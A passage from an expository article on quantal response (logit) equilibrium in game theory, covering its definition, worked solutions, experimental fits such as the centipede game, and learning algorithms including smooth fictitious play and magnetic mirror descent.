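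In the Nash equilibrium, the column player's payoffs determine how often the row player chooses Up. If the row player's prize were 1 instead of 9, the predicted probability of Up would still be 0.5, and only the column player's behaviour would change.

People don't behave like this. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same game with 1 added to every payoff, which changes neither the Nash equilibrium nor the logit choice probabilities. Row players chose Up significantly more than half the time, and column players chose Left significantly more than 10% of the time. Jack Ochs had published similar results in 1995 for a game with a 4 in place of the 9.

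Theorists had already modelled mistakes in games. Reinhard Selten used small "trembles" to rule out fragile equilibria, but he was interested in what happens as the trembles vanish. McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 analysis of an experiment allowed for errors, but the chance of an error did not depend on how much payoff the player would lose by making it.

*A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games* (Rosenthal, 1989) linked the two by requiring only that a strategy's probability never fall as its expected payoff rises. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes a version in which the probabilities rise linearly. Suppose each unit of payoff advantage adds 0.05 to an action's probability, starting from one half. In the game above, p = 0.5 + 0.05(10q − 1) and q = 0.5 + 0.05(1 − 2p), which gives p = 0.69 and q = 0.48, so the probability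 of Up is already well above one half. A linear rule reaches a probability of 1 when the payoff advantage is large enough. Here an advantage of 10 units makes the better action certain, so a single observed mistake of that size would refute the model.

### The definition

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the straight line with random utility, which econometricians were already using to model individual choices. Each player's payoffs are subject to random shocks that have mean zero and are independent across players. Players see their own shocks but know only the distribution of the others', so their opponents seem to randomise.

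With Gumbel shocks, player i chooses action a with the logit probability

Pᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a)) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the partition function for player i.

This formula has the same form as the one for a single chooser, but uᵢ(a) is now the average payoff from a when the other players choose according to their own probabilities, which come from the same formula. The equations therefore have to be solved together, and a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of probabilities that satisfies all of them. It is a fixed point, meaning that if the players expect each other to choose with these probabilities and respond to their expected payoffs by the logit rule, they produce the same probabilities.

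A QRE can be interpreted without assuming that players make mistakes. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) shows that a QRE is equivalent to an equilibrium of perfectly rational players in a game where each has private information about their own payoffs. John Harsanyi used the same construction in 1973 to justify mixed strategies, but he let the private shocks to payoffs shrink to zero, while a QRE keeps them. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) points out that the model can match any behaviour if the distribution of these shocks is unrestricted.

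### Solving the game

Write σ(x) for the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)), with x equal to λ times an action's payoff advantage. In the game above, the advantage of Up over Down is 9q − (1 − q) = 10q − 1, and the advantage of Left over Right is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. A logit equilibrium solves

p = σ(λ(10q − 1)) and q = σ(λ(1 − 2p)).

The equations have no closed-form solution, but a solution is easy to check. At λ = 1, p = 0.894 gives q = σ(−0.788) = 0.313, so 10q − 1 = 2.13, and σ(2.13) = 0.894 again. In the first equation p rises with q, and in the second q falls as p rises, so the two curves cross only once and this is the only equilibrium at λ = 1. The table gives the solution for other values of λ.

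| λ | Up (p) | Left (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Under the logit rule, the row player's own prize affects how often they choose Up. The row player is indifferent only if the column player plays Right nine times as often as Left, which requires Right to be better for the column player by ln(9)/λ, or 2.2 at λ = 1. But the column player can never gain more than 1 by switching, so at λ = 1 the chance of Left is at least σ(−1), or 27%. Up is then better than Down by at least 1.69, and the row player chooses it at least 84% of the time. If the prize were 1 instead of 9, both players would choose each action half the time at every λ.

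The effect fades slowly as λ grows. For large λ, the column player's odds of choosing Right over Left are close to the required nine to one, so Right's expected payoff must exceed Left's by about ln(9)/λ. This difference equals 2p − 1, so p is about 0.5 + 1.1/λ. The row player must therefore choose Up more than half the time to give the column player enough reason to avoid Left. As λ falls, noise raises the row player's probability of choosing Up from the Nash value of 0.5 to a peak of almost 0.90 near λ = 1.15. At lower values of λ, the added randomness brings that probability back towards 0.5.

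### Existence, and the limit as λ grows

Every finite game has at least one QRE. In the game above, each p determines the column player's response q, and the row player's response to q is a new value of p. This new value is always strictly between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the old one. It is higher than the old value at p = 0 and lower at p = 1, so the two are equal somewhere in between, which gives a QRE. For games with more players and actions, McKelvey and Palfrey use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from the set of all mixed strategies to itself leaves some point unchanged. The theorem applies because the logit rule, unlike a best response, has no jumps.

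McKelvey and Palfrey also proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ grows. Take a sequence of logit equilibria whose probabilities converge as λ goes to infinity, and suppose a player still uses action b in the limit although action a pays η more. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so far enough along the sequence a pays at least η/2 more than b. By the log-odds identity, b is then at most exp(−λη/2) times as likely as a. This bound shrinks to zero, so the player does not use b in the limit, a contradiction. Every player therefore uses only best responses in the limit, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

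Some Nash equilibria are not near any logit equilibrium. Suppose two people each earn 1 if both go to café A and nothing otherwise. If each is certain that the other will go to café B, neither gains by switching alone, so both going to B is a Nash equilibrium. But going to A is never worse than going to B, and it is better if there is any chance that the other person goes there, even by accident. A logit player therefore chooses A at least half the time at every λ, so no logit equilibrium is near the Nash equilibrium at B.

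### The branch that starts from uniform play

At λ = 0 every game has exactly one logit equilibrium, in which everyone chooses uniformly at random. As λ rises, the probabilities in this equilibrium trace a path called the principal branch. In generic games, meaning games whose payoffs contain no exact coincidences, the branch leads to a single Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed using the branch to choose among Nash equilibria when a game has several.

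Goeree and colleagues discuss an effort game that shows how this works. Two partners each choose high or low effort. High effort costs a partner 0.4 more than low effort, and each partner gains an extra 1 only if both choose high effort. The game has two Nash equilibria without randomisation, one where both choose high effort and one where both choose low, plus a third in which each chooses high effort with probability 0.4. If the other partner chooses high effort with probability p, the expected advantage of high effort is p − 0.4, so a logit equilibrium in which both choose high effort with the same probability solves p = σ(λ(p − 0.4)).

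Against a partner who chooses either effort level with equal probability, high effort has an expected payoff 0.1 higher than low effort. The probability of high effort on the branch therefore rises from one half to 0.53 at λ = 1 and 0.73 at λ = 3, and approaches 1 as λ grows. Solutions corresponding to the other two equilibria appear, separate from the branch, only when λ reaches about 6.9. At λ = 10, the probabilities of high effort in the three solutions are 0.997, 0.33 and 0.02.

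If the cost of effort rises to 0.6, high effort earns 0.1 less than low effort against a random partner, so the branch goes down and ends at low effort, even though both players would still earn twice as much if both chose high effort. The branch selects the action that is safer when a player has no idea what the other will do, which need not be the one that makes the players better off. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which Nash equilibrium the branch selects in any two-by-two coordination game. At a cost of exactly 0.5, the sort of coincidence that the word "generic" excludes, the branch selects neither high nor low effort, because choosing high effort with probability one half is a solution at every λ. Above λ = 4, two further solutions fork off symmetrically.

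The selection is open to question because it assumes that uniform play is the natural starting point, and uniform play depends on how the modeller lists the actions, just as the logit rule's choice probabilities depend on how the buses are listed. If the list contains ten near-identical versions of low effort and one of high effort, the branch starts with high effort at a probability of one in eleven and will probably end at a different equilibrium.

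The branch can also be difficult to trace. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) gives examples of games with a unique Nash equilibrium but several logit equilibria at intermediate λ. These include versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Fixing λ and calculating responses to responses until they settle does not always work either. In the 9-and-1 game this succeeds at λ = 1, but at λ = 3 the calculation ends up alternating between p = 0.17 and p = 1.00 and never finds the equilibrium at p = 0.80. Gambit, a software package for game theory, instead takes a small step in the direction the branch is heading, corrects the result with Newton's method, and repeats. It measures its steps along the curve rather than in fixed increments of λ.

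### Fitting the laboratory data

McKelvey and Palfrey tested the model on experiments others had already run, including Barry O'Neill's game with four actions per player, Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel's game with five, and Ochs's matching games. They estimated λ by maximum likelihood. For each λ, the model gives the equilibrium probability of every action, and the likelihood of the data is the product of the probabilities of all the choices people made. The estimate is the λ that maximizes this likelihood.

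In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for the Ochs game in which the row player's two prizes are in a ratio of four to one. In the Nash equilibrium of this game, the row player chooses Up 50% of the time and the column player chooses Left 20% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 cents, so λ is measured per 1982 cent.

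| Periods | Up, observed | Left, observed | Estimated λ | Up, fitted | Left, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The model fits the third block almost perfectly. In the first block, it is about right for the column player but predicts Up too often. The obvious explanation, that people became more precise with experience, from 1.85 to infinity, is only partly correct.

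One problem is the small sample size. Gambit's documentation page *Quantal response equilibria* counts the first block as 128 plays. It reproduces the 1995 estimate of λ but finds that the log-likelihoods in the original paper are exactly ten times too large. The error doesn't affect the estimates, but it makes them look far more certain than they are. With 128 plays, the first block's data are about half as likely at λ = 1 or λ = 3 as at 1.85, so the fall to 1.57 in the second block is not evidence of a real change. The rise to 3.31 has somewhat better support, since the third block's data are about six times as likely at 3.31 as at 1.85. The evidence against Nash equilibrium is much stronger, because the first block's data are about 1,700 times less likely under it than under the best logit equilibrium.

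Turocy also simulated 100 experiments in which two players with a true λ of 1.5 played the game 50 times. The estimates of λ averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17.

The last block covers only four periods, and its infinite λ is an artefact. At the observed frequencies, Up had a higher expected payoff than Down for the row player, and Left had a higher expected payoff than Right for the column player, yet both players chose the better action less than half the time, which no positive λ can describe. The estimate is still infinite because the Nash equilibrium is the point on the equilibrium curve closest to the data. Turocy also used a second method, which takes the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs, calculates each action's payoff from them, and finds the λ that best explains the choices. For the same four periods, this method gives λ = 0.

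For the other two experiments, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ at about 1.3 (O'Neill) and 0.25 (Rapoport and Boebel), again per 1982 cent. Prizes differed between the experiments, so the estimates are easier to compare after multiplying λ by the gap between the highest and lowest payoff. This gives about 12 for O'Neill's game, 3 for Rapoport and Boebel's, and 2 for the first block of Ochs's. The corrected values still differ, so λ is clearly not constant across games.

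### Games played in stages

The 1995 model treats each player as choosing a complete plan at the start. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends it to games played move by move. The paper treats each point at which a player has to decide as a separate agent. The agents of one player share that player's payoffs, but each has its own shock and responds by the logit rule to what all later agents are likely to do. The result is agent quantal response equilibrium, in which a player expects to make mistakes later and takes them into account now.

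The best-known application is the centipede game. Rosenthal (1981) introduced the game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, where he argued that players should assign a probability to every later choice and work backwards from there. In the version McKelvey and Palfrey ran in 1992, two players take turns choosing to "take" or "pass". Taking ends the game and gives the taker four times as much as the other player. Passing doubles both amounts and lets the other player take the larger one.

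| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

A perfectly rational player 2 takes at move 4, since $3.20 is more than $1.60. Player 1 expects this and takes at move 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 takes at move 2 and player 1 takes at move 1. In every Nash equilibrium, the game ends at the first move and the players receive 50 cents in total. In the experiment, this happened in only 7% of 281 games.

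The logit version of the calculation also starts at the end. With McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate of λ = 1.70 per dollar, player 2 takes at move 4 with probability σ(1.70 × 1.60) = 0.94. Passing at move 3 therefore gives player 1 a 94% chance of $0.80 and a 6% chance of $6.40, an average of $1.15. Taking gives $1.60, so player 1 takes with probability σ(1.70 × 0.45) = 0.68. At move 2, passing is worth $1.25 to player 2 and taking only $0.80, so player 2 takes with probability 0.32. At move 1, passing is worth $1.06 to player 1 and taking $0.40, so player 1 takes with probability 0.25.

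The calculation needs no fixed point, because each step uses only probabilities already known. It also explains why take rates rise through the game. Passing is a good bet at the first two moves because somebody may make a mistake later, when the prizes are large, but at the last move passing is itself a mistake.

McKelvey and Palfrey also ran a six-move version in which the prizes kept doubling. The table compares the observed take rates with those from two models. The logit estimates come from *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015). Goeree and colleagues fitted the power version of the rule, with weights of u^λ.

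| Move | Four-move game, observed | Logit, λ = 1.70 | Power, λ = 1.16 | Six-move game, observed | Logit, λ = 0.61 | Power, λ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 16% | 1% | 24% | 5% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 27% | 7% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% | 37% | 21% | 24% | 16% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 69% | 53% | 48% | 27% |
| 5 | | | | 73% | 84% | 37% |
| 6 | | | | 85% | 98% | 69% |

The logit model correctly predicts that taking becomes more common as the game goes on, but its predictions for the first and last moves are wrong. It predicts that about 66 of the 281 six-move games end at the first move, but only two did. It also predicts that almost nobody passes at the last move, because the logit rule depends on absolute payoff differences and a mistake there costs $6.40. The estimated λ also falls by almost two thirds between the two games. The power version depends on payoff ratios,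 and a single λ is enough for both games. It predicts the first move of the six-move game much better, but badly underestimates how often players take in the later moves.

Still, models fit far better when the probability of an error depends on how much payoff it loses. McKelvey and Palfrey compared their model with one in which people play the Nash equilibrium with some probability and otherwise choose at random. The best fit of that second model put the probability of equilibrium play at zero, so it did no better than predicting a coin toss at every move.

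In 1992, McKelvey and Palfrey explained the passing by supposing that a few players were altruists and that selfish players had reason to imitate them. In 1998 they argued that the agent model can account for the same behaviour without altruism. That seems fair for the general pattern, but the model's first-move predictions are so far off that the data hardly rule out altruists.

#### The same game, drawn differently

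Agent quantal response equilibrium violates the invariance principle, which many theorists accept. Under this principle, two descriptions of a game that give players the same overall strategies and payoffs should lead to the same behaviour, however the decisions are divided into steps.

Suppose a person has three equally good options, A, B and C. If she chooses among them in one step, the logit rule gives each a probability of 1/3. If she first chooses between A and "not A", and then between B and C, the agent model gives A a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because the agent at the first step values "not A" at its average payoff, the same as A's. If that agent instead used the soft maximum ln(Z)/λ, which is higher for two equally good options than for one, each probability would be 1/3 again.

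This is the red bus and blue bus problem again, except that here the order of decisions groups the options. Whether this is a flaw depends on how people play. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the model's departures from invariance match some of the findings of Andrew Schotter and colleagues, who in 1994 had people play games that differed only in such inessential ways.

The agent model also solves a technical problem. In ordinary theory, a player who reaches a point that should never occur has no basis for inferring what happened, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, does not cover events of probability zero. Theorists have proposed many extra conditions on what such a player should believe. Under the logit rule every action has positive probability, so players can reach every point in the game and Bayes' rule always applies. As λ grows, the equilibria approach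 sequential equilibria, in which every choice is optimal given reasonable beliefs, and following the branch from uniform play again selects one of them. McKelvey and Palfrey tested this selection on two sets of experiments with signalling games, in which one player has to infer what the other knows from the other's actions. It predicted behaviour correctly even where it conflicted with the intuitive criterion, one of the standard extra conditions.

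### Why a follower needs no fixed point

If the row player in the 9-and-1 game commits to a probability p of playing Up, and the column player sees p before choosing, the column player's response is q = σ(λ(1 − 2p)). At λ = 1, q is 0.50 when p = 0.5 and 0.31 when p = 0.89. This single equation gives a unique q for each p, and the column player needs to know only p and their own payoffs. The row player, as leader, can search for the p that gives them the highest expected payoff.

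In a QRE, the column player does not see p. To respond correctly at λ = 1, the column player must believe that Up has a probability of 0.89. That probability depends on the row player's payoffs, noise, and beliefs about the column player. The definition requires these beliefs to be correct but does not specify how players form them.

The difference also affects how hard λ is to estimate. For a QRE, the analyst has to solve for an equilibrium at every value of λ tried, and Turocy puts the practical limit at games with about 100 strategies in total. Turocy's second method avoids this by treating observed frequencies as beliefs, but in the simulations with a true λ of 1.5, its estimates averaged 1.35. When the follower has seen the commitment, the analyst knows the exact payoffs the follower compared and can fit λ directly.

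Goeree and colleagues quote an experimentalist as saying, "I like the QR but not the E." The objection is to the equilibrium assumption about players' beliefs, so it applies to a follower only when the follower has to guess the leader's commitment, as a burglar does after watching a guard's rounds for only a few nights.

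## Logit responses as a learning rule, 1990s onwards

To calculate a logit equilibrium, a player would need to know the other player's payoffs and noise, which people in experiments rarely do. Several simple learning rules lead to the same equilibrium without this knowledge. In each, a player works out how well each action would do against past play, then chooses by the logit rule. Economists studied these rules in the 1990s as models of people, and engineers now use similar rules to train game-playing software.

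### Smooth fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest learning model in game theory, fictitious play, in 1951. Two players play the same game many times. Each counts the other's past actions, treats the frequencies as the other's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, retell an example of how learning can go wrong. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both start by thinking that the other is slightly more likely to choose B. Both choose A, see that the other chose A, switch to B, and then switch back. Each plays A half the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but their choices match in every round, so they never earn anything.

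Smooth fictitious play uses a logit response instead of a best response. *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995) studies this exponential version. In the 9-and-1 game, suppose the column player has chosen Left in 20 of the first 50 rounds. Against a frequency of 0.4, Up has an expected payoff of 3.6 and Down 0.6, so at λ = 1 the row player chooses Up with probability σ(3.0) = 0.95. If the column player then chooses Left again, the frequency becomes 21/51. The row player needs to know only their own payoffs and the column player's past choices. In the A-or-B game, the randomness breaks the deadlock, and at any λ above 2 the players learn to choose different actions most of the time.

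The logit rule also guarantees that, whatever the opponent does, the player's long-run average payoff is nearly as high as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual frequencies. The shortfall comes from the noise and is at most ln(n)/λ per round, where n is the number of actions. This bound holds because the rule maximises average payoff plus entropy divided by λ. Always taking the best action has zero entropy, so the rule's payoff can be lower by at most its own entropy divided by λ, and that entropy is at most ln(n).

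No deterministic rule can offer such a guarantee in every game. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, an opponent who knew the rule could predict each move and win every round. Still, the guarantee is fairly weak. If the opponent alternates between heads and tails, a player who wins half the time meets the standard, although anyone who noticed the pattern would win every time.

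### Why averaging matters in the 9-and-1 game

In the 9-and-1 game, the logit responses are p = σ(λ(10q − 1)) for Up and q = σ(λ(1 − 2p)) for Left. Suppose the players have no memory. The column player responds to the current p, the row player responds to the resulting q, and so on. The table shows p after each full round, starting from 0.80.

| Round | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
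| 1 | 0.927 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.899 | 0.557 |
| 4 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.895 | 0.171 |

At λ = 1, p settles at its equilibrium value. At λ = 3, it starts within half a percentage point of the equilibrium but moves away and never settles.

The slopes of the two response curves explain the difference. The logistic curve σ has slope σ(1 − σ), so a small error in q changes the row player's response by 10λp(1 − p) times that error, and a small error in p changes the column player's response by −2λq(1 − q) times that error. At the λ = 1 equilibrium, these factors are 0.95 and −0.43, so a full round multiplies an error by about −0.41, which reverses its sign and shrinks it. At the λ = 3 equilibrium, near p = 0.80 and q = 0.15, the factors are 4.88 and −0.745, and a full round multiplies an error by about −3.6. Errors grow instead of shrinking once λ exceeds about 1.66.

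Now let each player respond to a running average, which moves only a fraction γ of the way towards the latest response. If the averages are off by x in p and y in q, then at λ = 3 the next errors are

new x = (1 − γ)x + 4.88γy

new y = (1 − γ)y − 0.745γx.

Measure the total error by S = 0.745x² + 4.88y². When we square the new errors and add them up with these weights, the terms in xy cancel, which leaves

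new S = [(1 − γ)² + 3.64γ²] S.

With γ = 1 there is no averaging and S grows 3.64-fold. For any γ below 0.43, S shrinks. The cancellation occurs because the players have opposing interests. An error that makes one player overshoot makes the other pull back, so the errors circle the equilibrium, and the factor (1 − γ)² shrinks them.

In fictitious play, γ after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), so it eventually falls below any threshold. A higher λ lowers the threshold, which only delays this. The threshold is about 4.4% at λ = 10, which takes 23 rounds to reach, and 0.044% at λ = 100, which takes about 2,250.

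This calculation covers only small errors. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, prove that the averaged process, treated as smooth motion without random draws, converges from any starting point in every two-player game that is zero-sum after rescaling. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The 9-and-1 game qualifies. Multiply the column player's payoffs by 5 and divide the column player's λ by 5, which together leave the column player's choices unchanged. Then subtract 4 from them whenever the row player chooses Up, and subtract 5 from the row player's payoffs under Left and 1 under Right. These subtractions don't affect either player's comparison of their own actions, and they give a zero-sum game:

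| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, −4 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

### Where play converges, and where it does not

Players draw actions at random, so their averages also move by chance. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, compare the averages with a differential equation in which each average moves steadily towards the current response. Each new round changes the averages less, so chance matters less over time and the averages come to follow the equation. In most of the games they study, they then find a quantity that rises along every path of the equation until the path reaches an equilibrium. Their results, given in the table, hold with probability one and cover many noise distributions besides the one behind the logit rule.

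| Type of game | What it means | Where beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | One player's gain is the other's loss | The unique equilibrium |
| Symmetric, with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy | Some mix of all the actions outperforms any nearby mix that invades the population | The unique equilibrium |
| Potential | A single shared payoff describes everyone's incentives | The set of equilibria, and normally a stable one |
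| Supermodular | When one player raises their action, the others gain more from raising theirs | The equilibrium if there is only one; otherwise the proof leaves possible exceptions |

When a game has several equilibria, early luck can decide which one players reach. In the effort game, where high effort costs 0.4 and two partners gain 1 each if both choose it, the middle of the three logit equilibria at λ = 10 is unstable even with averaging. If both partners overestimate the probability of high effort by one percentage point, each becomes 2.2 points more likely to choose it, so the errors reinforce each other. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) show in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* that, under mild conditions, players have some chance of reaching any stable equilibrium. Learning therefore doesn't always follow the principal branch, which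 leads to high effort here.

Benaïm and Hirsch also prove that, unless there is a lot of noise, learning almost never converges in James Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies. The first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. If winning pays 1 and losing pays nothing, the slope calculation shows that the equilibrium, in which everyone randomises evenly, is unstable for any λ above 4. An error now passes through three players before it returns with its sign reversed, and averaging can't damp it fast enough.

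Learning can also fail to converge in two-player games. Lloyd Shapley found a three-action game in 1964 in which fictitious play cycles forever, and Hofbauer and Sandholm note that adding noise doesn't always prevent such cycles. Hofbauer and Hopkins show that an isolated equilibrium in which both players use all their actions can be stable under every form of small noise they consider only if the game is zero-sum after rescaling. In other games, stability may depend on the exact shape of the noise, which nobody observes directly.

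People also tend to give recent rounds more weight, so γ stops shrinking and any cycles continue at a steady pace. Fudenberg and Levine's review discusses an experiment by John Morgan and colleagues with games whose equilibria are unstable under smooth fictitious play. The overall frequencies of play still looked very close to Nash equilibrium. A stable cycle could produce the same frequencies, so an experimenter who looks only at averages may mistake cycling for equilibrium.

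### Logit dynamics

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, studies players on a network who interact with their neighbours. From time to time, one player gets a chance to revise and chooses an action by the logit rule, responding to the neighbours' current actions rather than to an average of past play. Everyone else keeps their current action. This process is known as logit dynamics.

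A potential game has a function Φ that changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. In the long run, the share of time the players spend in each combination of actions is exactly exp(λΦ)/Z, where Z now sums exp(λΦ) over all combinations. A single logit chooser with payoff Φ would pick each combination with the same probability.

In the effort game, Φ is 0 when both partners choose low effort, −0.4 when only one chooses high, and 0.2 when both choose high. At λ = 10, the weights are 1 for both low, 0.018 for each of the two mismatched combinations, and 7.39 for both high. The partners both choose high effort 88% of the time and both choose low effort 12% of the time. As λ grows, the share of time they both choose high effort approaches 100%.

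However, play also takes much longer to reach its long-run pattern when λ is high. To leave low effort, one partner has to make a mistake that lowers their own payoff by 0.4, and the other has to revise before the first corrects it. At λ = 10 this takes about 110 revisions on average. At λ = 50 it takes about a billion, so partners who start with low effort will in practice stay there.

### Exponential weights

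Computer scientists use a rule in which the player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η × its total payoff so far), where η sets how strongly each round counts. After t rounds, the total payoff is t times the average, so this is smooth fictitious play with λ = ηt, and the player becomes steadily more precise as evidence accumulates. *Consistency of Vanishingly Smooth Fictitious Play* examines the guarantee for rules of this kind, in which the noise fades over time.

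The sum of the weights, Z, gives a short proof of how well exponential weights perform. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

1. With n actions, Z starts at n.
2. In each round, Z grows by a factor of at most exp(η × the player's expected payoff + η²/8), by a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding.
3. After T rounds, Z is at least as large as the weight of the best action, exp(η × that action's total payoff).

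Taking logarithms and combining these facts gives

best action's total − player's expected total ≤ ln(n)/η + ηT/8.

The left-hand side is the player's regret. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, setting η = 0.0235 keeps regret below 59, or 0.006 per round, even against an opponent who knows the rule.

If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium, though their current strategies need not be. In the 9-and-1 game, the calculation for small errors now lacks the factor (1 − γ)² that shrank them, so each round multiplies the total squared error by 1 + 0.45η². The current strategies spiral outwards at any η while their averages approach equilibrium. This is inconvenient when the strategy is a large neural network, because averaging the weights of many networks doesn't average their behaviour.

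### Entropy as a design choice

Engineers can stop the spiral by adding entropy to each player's objective, whether or not anyone in the game is boundedly rational. The added entropy also makes the solution of a two-player zero-sum game unique. If every payoff is zero, for example, any pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, but only uniform play maximises entropy.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, turn this into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. In each round, a player picks the new strategy π that maximises

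average payoff − (1/λ) KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, current strategy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π ln(π/ρ), which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first penalty pulls the strategy towards a fixed strategy ρ, the "magnet", and the second limits how far it can move in a round. The solution is

new π(a) ∝ [π(a) ρ(a)^(η/λ) exp(ηu(a))]^(1/(1 + η/λ)),

where u(a) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's current strategy. As λ goes to infinity, the magnet loses its pull and the formula becomes exponential weights.

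With two actions and a uniform magnet, the formula is easier to read in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of π(a)/π(b):

new log-odds = (1 − s) × old log-odds + s × λ(u(a) − u(b)), where s = η/(η + λ).

The last term is the log-odds of a logit response, so the algorithm moves a fraction s of the way towards that response in each round. This is much as a running average does, but here the current strategy itself converges.

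Sokota and colleagues prove that this update converges to the logit equilibrium in zero-sum games if both players use it with η no larger than 1/(λL²), where L is the size of the largest payoff. After t rounds, the KL divergence between the players' strategies and the equilibrium is at most (1/(1 + η/λ))^t times its starting value. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, λ = 3 allows η = 1/3, and the bound then falls by 10% per round. The proof also covers games played in stages, such as poker, if the players represent their strategies in a particular way.

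They tested a simpler version that updates separately at each decision point. It has no such proof, but it still converged in four small games, including two simplified forms of poker. In Leduc poker, it took fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach a strategy against which a perfect opponent could gain only about 0.08, while an earlier regularised method by Julien Pérolat and colleagues took 200,000. When adapted to find Nash equilibria, the simpler version was competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker games, but CFR+, an improved version of that method, was still the best.

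The magnet ρ can also be non-uniform, such as a record of how people usually play. The algorithm then converges to a policy π with π(a) proportional to ρ(a) exp(λu(a)), the same formula that Matějka and McKay derived for people with habits. In 2022, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues used this kind of pull toward human play to build programs that play well but still resemble humans.

#### Beyond zero-sum games

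Outside zero-sum games, entropy alone guarantees much less, as the three equilibria of the effort game show. Eric Mazumdar and colleagues added risk aversion in 2025. In one version, a player values an uncertain payoff u at −(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τu)], where E averages over the opponents' possible actions and τ sets the degree of risk aversion. This is a soft minimum again, now over the opponents' actions. An action that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0 is worth 0.84 at τ = 1 and 0.23 at τ = 10. With enough noise and enough risk aversion, the resulting equilibrium is practical to compute even when players' interests are only partly opposed.

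Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) extend this to games with too many situations to list in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Their algorithm estimates the value of each situation as a weighted sum of features and computes a risk-averse logit equilibrium at each step. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of games played, plus terms for approximation errors. They describe the equilibrium as unique, but this can't hold at every setting. With very little risk aversion, it reduces to the ordinary logit equilibrium, and the effort game has three of those at λ = 10.

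Estimated payoffs are always slightly wrong, and a tiny error can make a Nash equilibrium strategy jump. Gonzales and colleagues' more useful result is a proof that their equilibrium strategies change only in proportion to the error. In their experiments on coordination tasks, the software did about as well as Nash-based methods when playing with copies of itself, and was much more robust with partners that had trained separately.

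### Two kinds of λ

Experimenters use λ to describe people, and their estimate of its true or best-fitting value can be wrong. Sokota and colleagues instead choose λ so that their algorithm behaves well. Solving poker at λ = 10 is therefore not evidence that poker players have a λ of 10. Similarly, if people in an experiment have a λ of about 2, solving the game at λ = 20 because the answer looks more sensible predicts how more careful people would behave.

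An engineer who wants a Nash equilibrium can raise λ, since a player with n actions loses at most ln(n)/λ from noise. With two actions, the loss is at most 0.23 at λ = 3 and 0.007 at λ = 100. But the guaranteed speed of magnetic mirror descent falls with the square of λ. In matching pennies, it is guaranteed to cut the distance to equilibrium tenfold within 22 rounds at λ = 3, about 230 at λ = 10, and about 23,000 at λ = 100.

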